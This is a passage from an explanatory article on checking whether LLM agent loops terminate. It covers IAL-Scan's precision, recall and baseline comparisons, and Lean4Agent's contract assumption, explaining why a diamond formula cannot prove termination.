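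We can learn little from the differences in confirmed failures between the complete tool and its reduced versions. Three runs of the complete tool confirmed 68, 64 and 60 failures, and the counts for the reduced versions all fall within that range. The static candidates were the same in each run, so the variation came from GPT-5.5.

As baselines, the researchers gave the same projects to Codex and to GPT-5.5 without the static analysis. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures and made 140 reports. GPT-5.5, reading one file at a time, found 23 and made 183 reports. Codex had three minutes per project and ran out of time or failed on 75 projects, while GPT-5.5 was given at most 80 files per project and 3,000 characters per file. IAL-Scan used 4,200 tokens per project against Codex's 142,000, but the comparison doesn't establish what either baseline could find with looser limits.

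### What "confirmed" means

Two of the researchers confirmed reports by reading the code, without having to observe an endless run. They required a repeated path that included model calls, tool calls or other agent activity, depended on run-time results to continue, and had no strong bound. A confirmed report therefore refutes universal termination, assuming the model and tools can return whatever keeps the loop going.

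A loop reported for a missing cap may still rarely run for long. Suppose the model in the NVIDIA example returns an empty reply in 1% of calls, independently of earlier calls. The loop then stops with probability one, after 1.01 calls on average, and the chance of needing more than five calls is one in ten billion. The report is still correct, and the missing cap could matter a great deal if a fault in the model service made every reply empty.

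Of IAL-Scan's 74 reports, 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. Its recall, the share of all real failures that it finds, is unknown. The researchers examined 239 places in the code that a baseline had reported but IAL-Scan had not, and found 7 real failures. The 264 projects therefore contain at least 75 failures, so the tool's recall on them is at most 68/75, or about 91%. It could be much lower, because the count omits any failure that all three methods missed.

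The researchers also didn't run the baselines on the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates. The lack of a report doesn't prove that a project's loops terminate. The tool may have missed a loop, for instance if the project uses its own scheduler, and it doesn't check that every pass finishes.

### Proofs that assume the model can succeed

IAL-Scan looks for missing bounds. Another static method, *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), starts from the task and uses the proof assistant Lean to check whether the steps of an agent's workflow fit together. It first checks the workflow's structure, for example whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written.

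It then gives each step a precondition and a postcondition. For a step that writes a report, the precondition might be that a list of sources exists, and the postcondition that the report cites them. A language model derives these conditions from the instructions, and Lean checks that earlier steps establish every precondition. Conditions for loops and branches follow the principles that Pratt introduced in 1976.

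Lean can't prove that a language model will keep its side of such a contract, so Wang and colleagues assume it. Their assumption, called LLMExec, is that if a step's precondition is true, the step can produce a state where its postcondition is true. In the notation of dynamic logic, with A and B for the two conditions and α for the step, this is

A → ⟨α⟩B.

Like any diamond formula, this shows only that a successful outcome is possible. A workflow that passes the check is consistent with its stated conditions, but a run may still fail at any step. The system can examine a recorded run afterwards to find where the assumption failed, using Lean, ordinary Python checks and, for conditions stated only in words, another language model.

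Passing the check is still useful evidence of a workflow's quality. On a set of 50 hard programming problems, workflows that passed did an average of 14.8% better across five models than those that failed. On 100 questions about research papers, the difference was 9.1%. These tests measured task success, not termination.

The diamond is too weak to prove termination, for the same reason as in the convergence rule. If the contract for each pass is to leave one fewer ticket, Version C satisfies LLMExec because the agent can always do so. But the agent may still open a new ticket on every pass and never stop.
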